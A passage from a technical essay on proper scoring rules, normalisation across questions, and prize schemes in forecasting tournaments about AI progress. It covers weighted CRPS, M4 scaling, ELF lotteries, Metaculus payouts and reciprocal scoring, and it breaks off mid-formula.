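Scoring only the extreme outcomes is a drastic form of outcome weighting. The weight is 1 if the outcome passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so forecasters do best to report their belief restricted to outcomes past the threshold. If people examine forecasts of the time horizon only when it exceeds 64 hours, the entrant in the running example does best to state about 65 to 170 hours, even though they give that range less than a 5% chance.

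*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happens in public life. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it, without asking how often they had predicted crises that never came. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example, a shop that questions its sales forecast when the strawberries run out by midday. A forecaster who knows that forecasts are checked only after extreme events gains by exaggerating the chance of those events.

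Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was a signal plus noise, and the signal accounted for a third of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster saw the signal and gave the correct distribution. The "extremist" also saw it but added 2.5 to every forecast, which was 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
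|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the signal was strong, the perfect forecaster scored best even when only extreme outcomes were counted. Forecasts of AI a year ahead are probably closer to the case where the signal was weak. After a year of surprisingly fast progress, reviewing only the most surprising questions would make forecasters who habitually exaggerate look skilled. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome. For example, an organiser could take every forecast that put at least a 20% chance on a horizon above 64 hours, and count how often the horizon exceeded 64 hours.

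Organisers can still emphasise extremes with a proper rule. CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold y, and Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcome:

∫ w(y) (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

If w is 1 above 64 hours and 0 below, every question is still scored. Forecasters who put too much probability above 64 hours score worse when the horizon turns out short. In the simulation, the extremist scored 0.575 under such a rule and the perfect forecaster scored 0.018. For the log score, an organiser can use the density for outcomes past the threshold and treat all other outcomes as a single category. The working paper *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* uses this approach to build many proper rules that focus on one region.

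Choosing a scale also sets these weights. The scoringrules documentation page *Weighted scoring rules* reports a 2024 result that the weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS after transforming both the forecast and the outcome. For instance, CRPS in doublings is CRPS in hours with each threshold y weighted in proportion to 1/y. Dividing by the threshold therefore keeps the score proper, unlike dividing by the outcome.

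Giving extreme outcomes more weight may not help an organiser identify the better forecaster. In Lerch and colleagues' first tests, the ordinary log score was usually at least as good as the weighted rules at telling a correct distribution from a wrong one. The main reason to weight extreme outcomes is to direct entrants' effort towards them.

### Adding up questions with different units

A tournament that asks about benchmark scores, revenues and time horizons has to put the penalties on a common scale before adding them. The table compares possible divisors for the interval score, measured in doublings. In the row on other entrants' penalties, every other entrant is assumed to state an interval of 4 to 64 hours.

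| Divisor | Depends on the outcome? | What an entrant can influence | Best range in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of an answer range published in advance | No | Nothing | 4 to 64 hours |
| Past changes in the quantity | No | Nothing | 4 to 64 hours |
| The outcome in hours | Yes | Nothing | 2 to 31 hours |
| Other entrants' average penalty | Yes | Nothing, without collusion | 4.8 to 53 hours |
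| Width of the entrant's own range | No | Everything | As wide as possible |

Dividing by the answer range is the simplest safe choice, but the organiser's guess about the range then sets each question's weight. Doubling the range halves the weight. The organiser also has to set the range before seeing the answers. To measure how informative experts are, Nane and Cooke use a range 20% wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value. If penalties were divided by such a range, entrants could manipulate the divisor. Once an entrant's range contained the outcome and everyone else's answers, widening it further would leave the penalty at 1/1.2, or 0.83, because the divisor would grow in proportion to the width.

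#### Past variability and the M4 competition

The M4 competition, run by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his team, asked for forecasts of 100,000 data series on subjects such as finance, industry and demography. The organisers used the mean scaled interval score, which Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set out after entering the competition:

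scaled score = average interval score ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the past data.

Here yₜ is the value in period t, and m is the number of periods in a seasonal cycle, such as 12 for monthly data and 1 for yearly data. For monthly sales, the divisor is the average absolute change from the same month a year earlier. M4 asked for 95% intervals, so the multiplier on a miss was 40. Competitors could compute the divisor from the published history, so the score stayed proper. The organisers' page, University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, also reports how far each method's coverage was from 95%.

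Researchers still use the score, for instance in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (2026). A competition that covers only one kind of quantity may not need the divisor. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), on deaths in armed conflict, averaged the interval scores without dividing them.

The average past change in raw units is a poor scale for penalties when a quantity grows exponentially, because it depends on how much history the organiser includes. Suppose a time horizon doubled every year and went from 1 hour to 16 in four years, an average change of 3.75 hours a year. If the organiser also includes the two years before that, when it grew from 15 minutes to 1 hour, the average falls to 2.6 hours and every scaled penalty rises by 43%. Castle and colleagues show more generally that, for a series that grows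 steadily on a log scale, a closely related M4 measure of error rises roughly in proportion to the length of the history. If the organiser measures change in doublings instead, the average is one per year with either starting date.

New benchmarks pose a different problem because they have little or no history. If the best score hasn't changed yet, the divisor in the scaled error is zero. Castle and colleagues set the scaled error to zero for series that had never changed, but in a tournament that would remove the question from the scoring.

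#### Other entrants' scores

Dividing by other entrants' penalties adjusts for how hard each question turned out to be, but it also changes an entrant's best range, because those penalties depend on the outcome. In the table's example, the other entrants get a penalty of 4 if the horizon falls within their range and 24 if it reaches 128 hours, so an entrant's own penalty counts only one-sixth as much at 128 hours. Because a big miss counts for less when everyone else has missed too, the entrant's best range shrinks to 4.8 to 53 hours, which has an 85% chance of containing the outcome.

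The distortion is much larger for someone who is less certain than the crowd. The entrant who is twice as unsure does best by stating a range of about 3.6 to 71 hours, which has a 62% chance of a hit, instead of the honest 1 to 256. This divisor therefore draws people towards the crowd's range and hides disagreement that a tournament might want to reveal.

Bosse and colleagues describe a milder practice, in which the organiser divides a forecaster's average score over many questions by the average score of a baseline or of other forecasters. They call this technically improper, but established and "largely unproblematic". As with the Brier score, the incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of independent questions grows, but questions on AI are rarely independent.

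If organisers divide by the standard deviation of all entrants' penalties, as some may prefer, a single blunder can distort the whole question. Suppose 19 entrants have penalties with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a twentieth mixes up hours and minutes and gets 82. The standard deviation rises to about 17. A gap of 3 points between two careful entrants shrinks from two standard deviations to less than a fifth of one, so the question barely affects how the other 19 compare with one another.

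Trimming or winsorising the scores solves this if the organiser does it only when computing the divisor. Trimming drops the most extreme scores, and winsorising replaces scores beyond a chosen percentile with the score at that percentile. In the example, dropping the worst score brings the standard deviation back to 1.5. Neither method makes the rule proper, because the remaining scores still depend on the outcome. If the organiser also winsorises the entrant's own score, the penalty is capped at a level nobody knows in advance.

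Removing whole forecasts for being far from the outcome creates a similar problem. Bosse and colleagues removed a few apparently erroneous forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's forecasts, to show the effect of the log scale more clearly. They say a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

A safer way to use the crowd is to divide an entrant's score by the typical width of the other entrants' ranges. The entrant can't change that width, and it is fixed once entries close. The rule stays proper as long as the entrant doesn't think the others' widths carry information about the outcome.

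#### The forecaster's own spread

Dividing the interval score by the entrant's own width gives 1 for every hit and rewards ever wider ranges. For full distributions, Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, found a way to use the forecaster's own spread and keep the rule proper. They start from the problem that average CRPS gives more importance to questions with large uncertainty. Their scaled CRPS, written as a penalty, is

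E|X − x| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. Stating a wider distribution lowers the first term when the outcome is far away, but raises the second. The two balance at the honest spread. Changing from hours to minutes adds the same constant to everyone's penalty, as with the log score. Bosse and colleagues object that the result is hard to interpret and doesn't measure relative error.

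### What epidemic forecasts show about log scales

Scoring forecasts on a log scale can achieve much of the normalisation that a divisor provides. Bosse and colleagues tested this on predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022. They used seven models that had forecast both quantities often enough, one to four weeks ahead, in 32 locations. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which they scored with the weighted interval score, an average of quantile losses that approximates CRPS. They applied it first to the raw counts and then to the logarithm of the count plus one.

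On the raw scale, large outbreaks dominated the scores because penalties grew almost in proportion to the predicted number, roughly as its 0.83 to 0.89 power. On the log scale, penalties barely depended on the predicted number and were slightly higher for the smallest places. Raw-scale scoring penalised models most for predicting further growth after a peak had passed, while log-scale scoring penalised them more for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low.

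For a single forecast, the two scales mostly ranked the models the same way. Rankings based on average scores changed noticeably between scales, because different questions had the most influence on the averages. The Hub's combined forecast stayed first on both. One model that often overshot ranked higher on the log scale. A simple baseline model did worse there, because its ranges often reached down to zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms.

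The argument about growth rates also applies to AI. If a quantity grows exponentially, the error in its logarithm is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. Suppose the time horizon doubles twice in a year, from 4 hours to 16. A forecaster who expected one doubling predicted 8 hours, and one who expected three predicted 32. Both were wrong by one doubling, but their errors in hours are 8 and 16. Scoring on a raw scale therefore penalises overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount.

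Equal weighting across questions carries over less reliably to AI tournaments. It worked for COVID-19 because errors grew roughly in proportion to the counts, and the researchers could check this against thousands of forecasts. AI tournaments have far fewer resolved questions, and forecast errors on a benchmark shrink as scores approach its ceiling. Measuring errors in doublings may still give some questions much larger penalties than others, because forecasters are much less certain about some growth rates.

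Quantities that can be zero, such as a count of serious AI incidents, need an offset like the 1 that Bosse and colleagues added to each count. Their rule of thumb is that an offset makes little difference to values more than five times its size. An offset of one hour would therefore be too large for the shortest time horizons in the running example. It would reduce the penalty for a miss at 2 hours from 20 to 15, but the penalty at 128 hours would still be almost 20.

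Keeping a raw scale can also make sense for some questions, because large outbreaks matter more to public health than small ones, and an error of $50 billion in AI revenue matters more to investors than one of $5 million. Bosse and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can add scores from several scales, weighted by what the users of the forecasts care about. The total is still proper if the organiser fixes those weights before entrants answer.

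## Prizes for the top ranks

Once an organiser has put all the penalties on a common scale, they can add them up, rank the entrants and pay the ones at the top. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their lowest average penalty when they report honestly. But an entrant who is paid only for finishing first cares more about the chance of beating everyone else, and a dishonest report often improves that chance.

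### One question and a hundred honest rivals

Suppose the entrant in the running example has 100 rivals who share the same belief and state the honest range of 4 to 64 hours. The organiser uses the interval score in doublings, gives one prize to whoever has the lowest penalty and breaks ties by drawing lots. If the entrant also states the honest range, all 101 penalties are equal whatever happens, so the entrant has a 1 in 101 chance of winning.

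The entrant could instead state a range only 0.2 doublings wide around the median, or about 15 to 17 hours. The rivals' penalty is never below 4. The entrant's penalty is 0.2 plus 20 for each doubling by which the outcome falls outside the range, so it stays below 4 if the outcome misses the range by less than 3.8/20 = 0.19 doublings. The entrant therefore wins whenever the outcome is within 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29 doublings of the median, which has a probability of 2Φ(0.29/1.216) − 1, or 19%. The narrower range raises the chance of winning from 1% to 19%, even though it raises the expected penalty from 5.0 to 17.7.

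| Stated range | Expected penalty | Winning outcomes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 64 hours, like the rivals | 5.0 | Drawing of lots among 101 | 1% |
| 15 to 17 hours | 17.7 | Within 0.29 doublings of 16 hours | 19% |
| 32 to 64 hours | 24.3 | Above 29 hours | 24% |
| 8 to 32 hours | 7.6 | Within 1.1 doublings of 16 hours | 63% |
| Just inside 4 to 64 hours | 5.0 | Anything inside the range | 90% |
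| 1 to 256 hours | 8.0 | More than 2.2 doublings from 16 hours | 7% |

Narrowing the range slightly at both ends works far better than the extreme bet, because the narrowed range beats all 100 rivals whenever it contains the outcome. This depends on the rivals being identical, which real rivals never are, but the example shows that no common range is stable. If everyone states the same range, a slightly narrower one wins when the outcome falls inside it and a slightly wider one wins when the outcome falls outside the common range, so one of the two wins at least half the time.

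The rank prize also gives an entrant who is twice as unsure a reason to understate their uncertainty by half. Under their own beliefs, the honest range of 1 to 256 hours has a 37% chance of beating the 100 rivals, because it wins only when the outcome is a surprise, while a range just inside 4 to 64 hours has a 59% chance.

### Few questions that move together

The bold bets in the table would have almost no chance of winning across many independent questions. Suppose an entrant states the equivalent of 32 to 64 hours on each of ten questions like this one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of beating the honest crowd is about 1 in 10,000. But if every outcome depends only on the general pace of AI progress, the ten questions amount to one, and the chance is still 24%.

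Real questions on AI lie somewhere between these cases. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a shared cause makes the best forecaster lose. All the events in a tournament have the same chance of happening, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Nobody knows which it is, so the right forecast for each event is 50%. Yet over many events, a forecaster who says 50% every time always loses, either to a rival who says 25% throughout or to one who says 75%. In an AI tournament, the two chances could stand for a slow year and a fast one, and an entrant who honestly doesn't know which is coming would lose to someone who guessed right.

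### Exaggeration between rivals

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) began the formal study of such contests in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, which models two forecasters predicting a single yes/no event. Each forecaster wants both a good score under a proper rule and a bonus for beating the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate by stating a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

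*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a prize for first place can reward misreporting. You believe an event is 80% likely, and your only rival forecasts 90%. If you forecast 80%, you win only if the event doesn't happen, which you think is 20% likely. If you forecast 91%, you win if it does happen, so you think your chance of winning is 80%.

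Exaggeration also misleads anyone who reads the forecasts. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that well-calibrated forecasters who compete this way will look overconfident. A reader can correct for the incentives and recover calibrated probabilities, but needs to know how much each forecaster cares about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose strictly proper joint scoring rules that give rivals a reason to cooperate.

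When the forecast is a number, a forecaster may do best by reporting a value slightly different from their true estimate. In another example from Witkowski and colleagues, three forecasters know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the prize goes to the nearest guess. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If two say 0.5 and the third says just under 0.5, the third wins almost half the time, but would win only a quarter of the time by saying 0.

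Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, show that with very many entrants, the expected reward for a guess is the probability density the forecaster gives it, divided by the share of rivals who would make the same guess if it were right. A guess that many rivals share therefore has a low expected reward, even if it is likely to be right. If everyone held the belief in the running example, some entrants could gain by changing their guesses until the guesses were spread out in the same bell shape as the belief. The spread of guesses would then show the uncertainty in that belief, although no single guess would.

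### Luck at the top of the table

Rank prizes can go to the wrong contestant even if everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes/no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant stated the true probability plus or minus a personal error, with the sign chosen at random for each question. The errors were spread evenly across contestants from 0 to 30 percentage points, and the contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

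The most frequent winners ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won, even though the more accurate of any two contestants was more likely to score better. A contestant whose error was 5 points smaller than another's had about a 75% chance of the better score, and a 10-point difference raised that chance to about 90%.

Aldous explains the paradox with a case in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always scores 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. The best forecasters all get nearly the same score, but the scores of the many mediocre ones vary widely, so a few of them will come out ahead by luck.

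The result depends on how good the best contestants are. When Aldous raised the errors to between 15 and 45 points, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, though they won less often than one might guess. He also warns that his main model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters share evidence and tend to err in the same direction. In another version, half the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. Some of these biased contestants won when unusually many or unusually few events happened, as would happen in a surprising year for AI.

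### Lotteries that make honesty optimal

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but an entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false report must sometimes do as well as the true one. They solve this by drawing the winner at random, with better forecasts given a higher chance of winning.

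Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, needs a proper rule whose penalties lie between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score. After a yes/no question with n entrants resolves, the organiser works out each entrant's penalty and the average penalty of the other entrants. Each entrant then has a chance of winning equal to

(1/n) × (1 + others' average penalty − own penalty),

and the organiser draws the winner with those chances. They add up to 1, because the differences cancel, and none can be negative. As with the Peer score, the comparison with the others' average doesn't change the best report, so honesty gives the best chance of winning. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had already used this subtraction to set payments.

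*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a contest on an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. If the lowest penalty wins, Alice can never win, although she is the best forecaster. Under the ELF lottery, she has a 39% chance of winning whether or not the event happens. Bob and Charlie each have a 51% chance if they are on the right side and 11% if not, an average of 31%.

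With several questions, the organiser can average each entrant's chances of winning across the questions and hold a single lottery. Entrants then do best by reporting their true beliefs, however strongly the questions are correlated. But with n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance of the prize. Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win.

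I-ELF is truthful only if entrants also believe that the questions are independent. Winning one more lottery matters only when the race is close. If the questions are correlated, the outcome of one is evidence about how close the race is, so a win matters more under some outcomes than others. This has the same effect as weighting a score by the outcome, and it makes an entrant's best report differ from their belief.

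Both versions also work for numbers if the penalty has a limit. If the organiser limits outcomes to between 1 and 256 hours, for example, the interval score can't exceed 160, and dividing it by 160 gives penalties between 0 and 1. If one of 100 entrants states 8 to 32 hours instead of their honest 4 to 64, and the others are honest, that entrant's chance of winning falls from 1% to 0.984%. The lottery therefore removes the incentive to cheat but gives entrants very little incentive to be careful. The log score has no limit, so it can't be used. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can rank forecasters by it.

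#### How many questions it takes

These lotteries need many questions to pick a good forecaster reliably. Frongillo and colleagues count a forecaster as near-best if their average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. This standard is loose: someone who was 30 percentage points off on every question would meet it even if the best forecaster were perfect. Even so, the original proof for I-ELF required roughly a million questions for 100 entrants.

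Frongillo and colleagues tightened the proof, so that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n instead of n² log n. For 100 entrants and a 95% chance of success, their formula still gives about 440,000 questions. If everyone reported honestly and the best total score won, about 1,500 would be enough. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and easier cases could need far fewer.

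They then propose a mechanism that is only approximately truthful. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to exp(−η × total Brier score), where the organiser chooses η. When η is small, the chance of winning is almost linear in the score on any one question, so the best report is close to the honest one. With η = 0.01 and independent events, any report more than 4 percentage points from the entrant's true belief is always worse than some other report. The number of questions needed then grows only with log n.

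The small η that keeps entrants honest also makes the winner of a short contest almost random. If an entrant's average Brier score is 0.10 lower (better) than a rival's, their total over 50 questions is 5 points lower. With η = 0.01, they are only 5% more likely to win than the rival.

Correlation between questions raises the required number further. In their 2023 paper, Frongillo and colleagues extend the guarantee to questions that come in blocks, with up to b questions strongly linked to any one of them. The number required grows with b². For the same 100 entrants and the same standard, their formula gives about 390,000 questions when b is 1 and about 10 million when b is 5. The outcomes of all the questions outside the block must also, taken together, shift the chance of an event by less than half a percentage point. AI questions would hardly ever meet that condition, because someone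 who knew the results on nine benchmarks could infer a good deal about the tenth.

### Why a long contest may not restore honesty

Most organisers use none of these lotteries. They give the prize to the entrant with the best total score, a method researchers call Simple Max. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that entrants are not always roughly honest under Simple Max, even with many questions, because a forecaster who is far ahead gains by playing safe. Many people assume that enough questions would prevent this.

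In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always either 10% or 90%, and the others know nothing and say 50%. If the informed forecaster honestly gives the likelier outcome 90% each time, they beat the others under the Brier score as long as the unlikely outcome happens on fewer than 30% of the questions. If they say 70% instead, they win as long as it happens on fewer than 40%. Their average score gets worse, but they are less likely to lose the prize through bad luck. Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging still helps however many questions there are.

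Hedging gains the informed forecaster very little, however. With 32 questions, it lowers their chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 180,000. An entrant would have to be very sure of their lead to find this worth the effort. Readers of the forecasts lose much more, because the best-informed person in the contest reports 70% instead of 90%.

Monroe and colleagues also give conditions under which two contestants report probabilities close to what they believe. Each must be unsure enough about the other's reports and about the outcomes, and neither can expect to be far ahead. A contestant's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with their score, so whatever improves the expected score also improves the chance of winning. They expect these conditions to hold in contests with a moderate number of questions. But their proof covers only two contestants and independent events, so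 it doesn't apply to the typical AI tournament.

### How Metaculus divides its prize money

Many tournaments divide a prize pool among entrants instead of paying a single winner. Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each entrant's Peer scores and paid prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Tournaments that end after 1 June 2025 also pay no prize below $50, and that money goes to entrants with higher scores.

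Squaring makes the payout convex, meaning that each extra point is worth more than the one before. Suppose an entrant can have a certain total of 100, or an even chance of 0 or 200. Both average 100, but the average square is 10,000 for the safe total and 20,000 for the gamble. More generally, if an entrant's total has mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of its square is

μ² + s².

An entrant can raise the first part by forecasting better and the second by taking risks. The floor at zero makes risk more valuable, because a very negative total leaves the entrant no worse off than a slightly negative one. The $50 minimum also makes risk more valuable for anyone on course for a $40 prize.

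Metaculus describes its method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The formula supports this. For example, an entrant might gain 10 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 50.

| Number of questions | Skill (μ²) | Risk (s²), independent questions | Risk (s²), questions that move as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
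| 100 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 25,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000,000 |

With independent questions, skill accounts for most of the expected prize after 100 questions and nearly all of it after 1,000. If the questions are perfectly correlated, risk contributes 25 times as much to the expected prize as skill, however many questions there are. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated with others in the same tournament. This limits how many times a forecaster can be rewarded for the same bet, but organisers would have to judge the correlations accurately in advance.

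An entrant who agrees with the crowd has a particularly strong reason to gamble. If the entrant in the running example submits the same curve as everyone else, their Peer score and prize are both zero. On a single question, a curve half as wide scores above zero about 50% of the time, and one twice as wide about 17% of the time. Both have a positive expected prize because a prize can't fall below zero.

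The previous rule encouraged even more risk. Prizes were proportional to an entrant's "take", which Metaculus (2022) defines as the exponential of their total score, multiplied by the share of the time they had a forecast standing. On a yes/no question, the score was the logarithm of the entrant's probability for what happened divided by the community's median probability for it. The exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving the ratio of the two probabilities. If the community median is 50% and an entrant believes 60%, stating q gives an expected ratio of 0.6 × q/0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − q)/0.5 = 0.8 + 0.4q. This rises all the way to q = 100%, so an entrant with a small share of the pool who wanted the most money on average had an incentive to state 100%, as under the naive linear rule.

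Metaculus based this system on Kelly betting, a method for choosing stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. A bettor with that aim maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and does best by reporting honestly. But people who enter a tournament for its prize money may care about the money itself rather than its logarithm. In Metaculus's published example, one of three forecasters takes 78% of a $1,000 pool. This rule had no floor at zero, so the other two still earned $108 and $45 despite negative scores, and a bot that copied the median earned $68.

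### The relative Brier score on Good Judgment Open

Some platforms' scoring rules gave entrants a reason to misreport even without a prize. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites on the same software was improper. These sites averaged an entrant's daily Brier scores, subtracted the crowd's average, and multiplied the result by the participation rate (the share of days on which the entrant had an active forecast). If a question resolved early, only the days before resolution counted.

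Sempere and Lawsen take a question that has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and will otherwise resolve no after a year. An entrant states p for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. If the answer is yes, the two weeks are the question's whole life, so the penalty is (1 − p)². If it is no, they make up only 2 of 52 weeks, and the penalty is (2/52)p². The expected penalty is therefore

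0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p = 74%. The entrant does best to state 74% while believing 10%. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change this.

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. If there is a 1% chance that a two-year question resolves yes after one day, the best report on that day is about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% because they enter the 1% as 1 in their formula. The solution, which Metaculus already used, is to weight each score by the share of the question's planned duration that it covers. In the two-week example, the two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the question resolves early, and the best report is 10%.

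Sempere and Lawsen offer a question on Good Judgment Open as possible evidence of the effect. It asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, and the crowd's forecast was too high at the start, as the flawed rule would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters did this on purpose, and suggest that people may learn from whatever the scores reward.

Good Judgment Inc, the company behind the site, replied that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the problem during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, but the other participants voted against a correction. It added that its professional forecasters use a separate platform with a proper rule. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) still describes a score multiplied by the participation rate, defined as the percentage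 of "possible days" with an active forecast. Whether this rule is proper depends on whether possible days run to the planned closing date, which the FAQ doesn't specify.

Sempere and Lawsen describe several other problems that would remain under a proper rule. An entrant who wants a low average Brier score should skip hard questions, even if they know the exact probability. An entrant who wants a good total relative to the crowd should copy the crowd on every question they know nothing about. Anyone can improve their relative score by opening fake accounts that forecast badly.

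Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen about writing fewer comments, especially in tournaments with prizes. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers eventually required each participant to write at least three comments.

### Do reputation, small stakes and many questions keep people honest?

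Defenders of ordinary rank prizes can reply that few people would bother to distort their forecasts, because the prizes are small, a reputation for accuracy is worth more than one lucky win, and gambling usually hurts a forecaster's score over a long list of questions.

The best-supported argument is that having many questions reduces the gain from distorting forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five numerical questions, a perfect forecaster and 30 less accurate rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% after distorting one forecast and 17.3% after distorting two. With about ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. But in a separate simulation with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while entrants who placed their forecasts slightly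 off-centre did so about 15% of the time. These simulations used independent outcomes, so they probably understate the problem for questions on AI.

Some forecasters have aimed for a top rank even when the stakes were small. Witkowski and colleagues report that the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, later explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Status can tempt people as much as money. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme from which the company grew, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", a title that can help a career.

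Reputation encourages honest forecasting less reliably than the reply implies. Marinovic and colleagues study forecasters who want clients to think they have good private information. A client who expects honest forecasts will infer the private information behind each one. A forecaster can then look better informed by giving a forecast closer to the consensus than their own estimate is. A contest pushes forecasts away from the consensus, and in their model the two incentives cancel out only at one exact balance between them. An entrant in an AI tournament who cares about reputation might therefore give a conventional range instead of a bold one. Sempere and Lawsen add that forecasters can choose which results to publicise, which weakens the penalty for failed gambles.

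Field evidence comes from finance, where analysts earn more if they are more accurate than their peers. Jin (2022), in *Does Competition Improve Information Quality*, finds that this leads analysts to distort their earnings forecasts to stand out, but also makes them less inclined to give the over-optimistic forecasts that their other incentives encourage. So competition can improve forecasts where it offsets a stronger existing bias. An anonymous forecaster of benchmark scores has no obvious bias of this kind, though an employee of an AI company might.

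Averaging may also reduce the harm from distorted forecasts. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary, *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) finds that the average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones in a model where forecasters have both shared and private information. Honest forecasters all use the shared information, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Strategic forecasters exaggerate, which gives more weight to their private information. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports. The result also concerns single best guesses rather than ranges. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when an organiser averages the centres of people's ranges, but if a prize has led everyone to give too narrow a range, the average range will also be too narrow.

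## Questions that resolve late, change or never resolve

Every rule and prize described so far needs an outcome. Many important questions about AI, such as its effect on the economy by 2050, won't have one when the organiser pays the prizes. Others, such as how a law that nobody passed would have changed things, never will. If a question has no outcome by the time the prizes are paid, an entrant's report on it can't affect their reward. The honest range then has the same expected penalty as any other, so the rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper.

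The incentive is proportional to the chance that the question will resolve in time. Halving the range in the running example adds 2.6 to the expected penalty. If the entrant thinks the question has a one in ten chance of resolving in time, whatever the outcome, halving the range adds only 0.26. Withholding the prize money until the answer is known would restore the full penalty, but few people will work hard now for a prize in 2050. Organisers therefore look for something they can score sooner.

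### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The scores are ready within days. The hope is that the best way to predict careful forecasters is to work out the true answer.

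That hope depends on what each forecaster expects of the others. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. An answer of zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three give the same number, nobody gains by changing theirs, so agreeing on zero is as stable as agreeing on 500 million. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, only 500 million can win.

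A more general model gives each forecaster a reward of

−a(f − θ)² − b(f − m)² − cost of effort,

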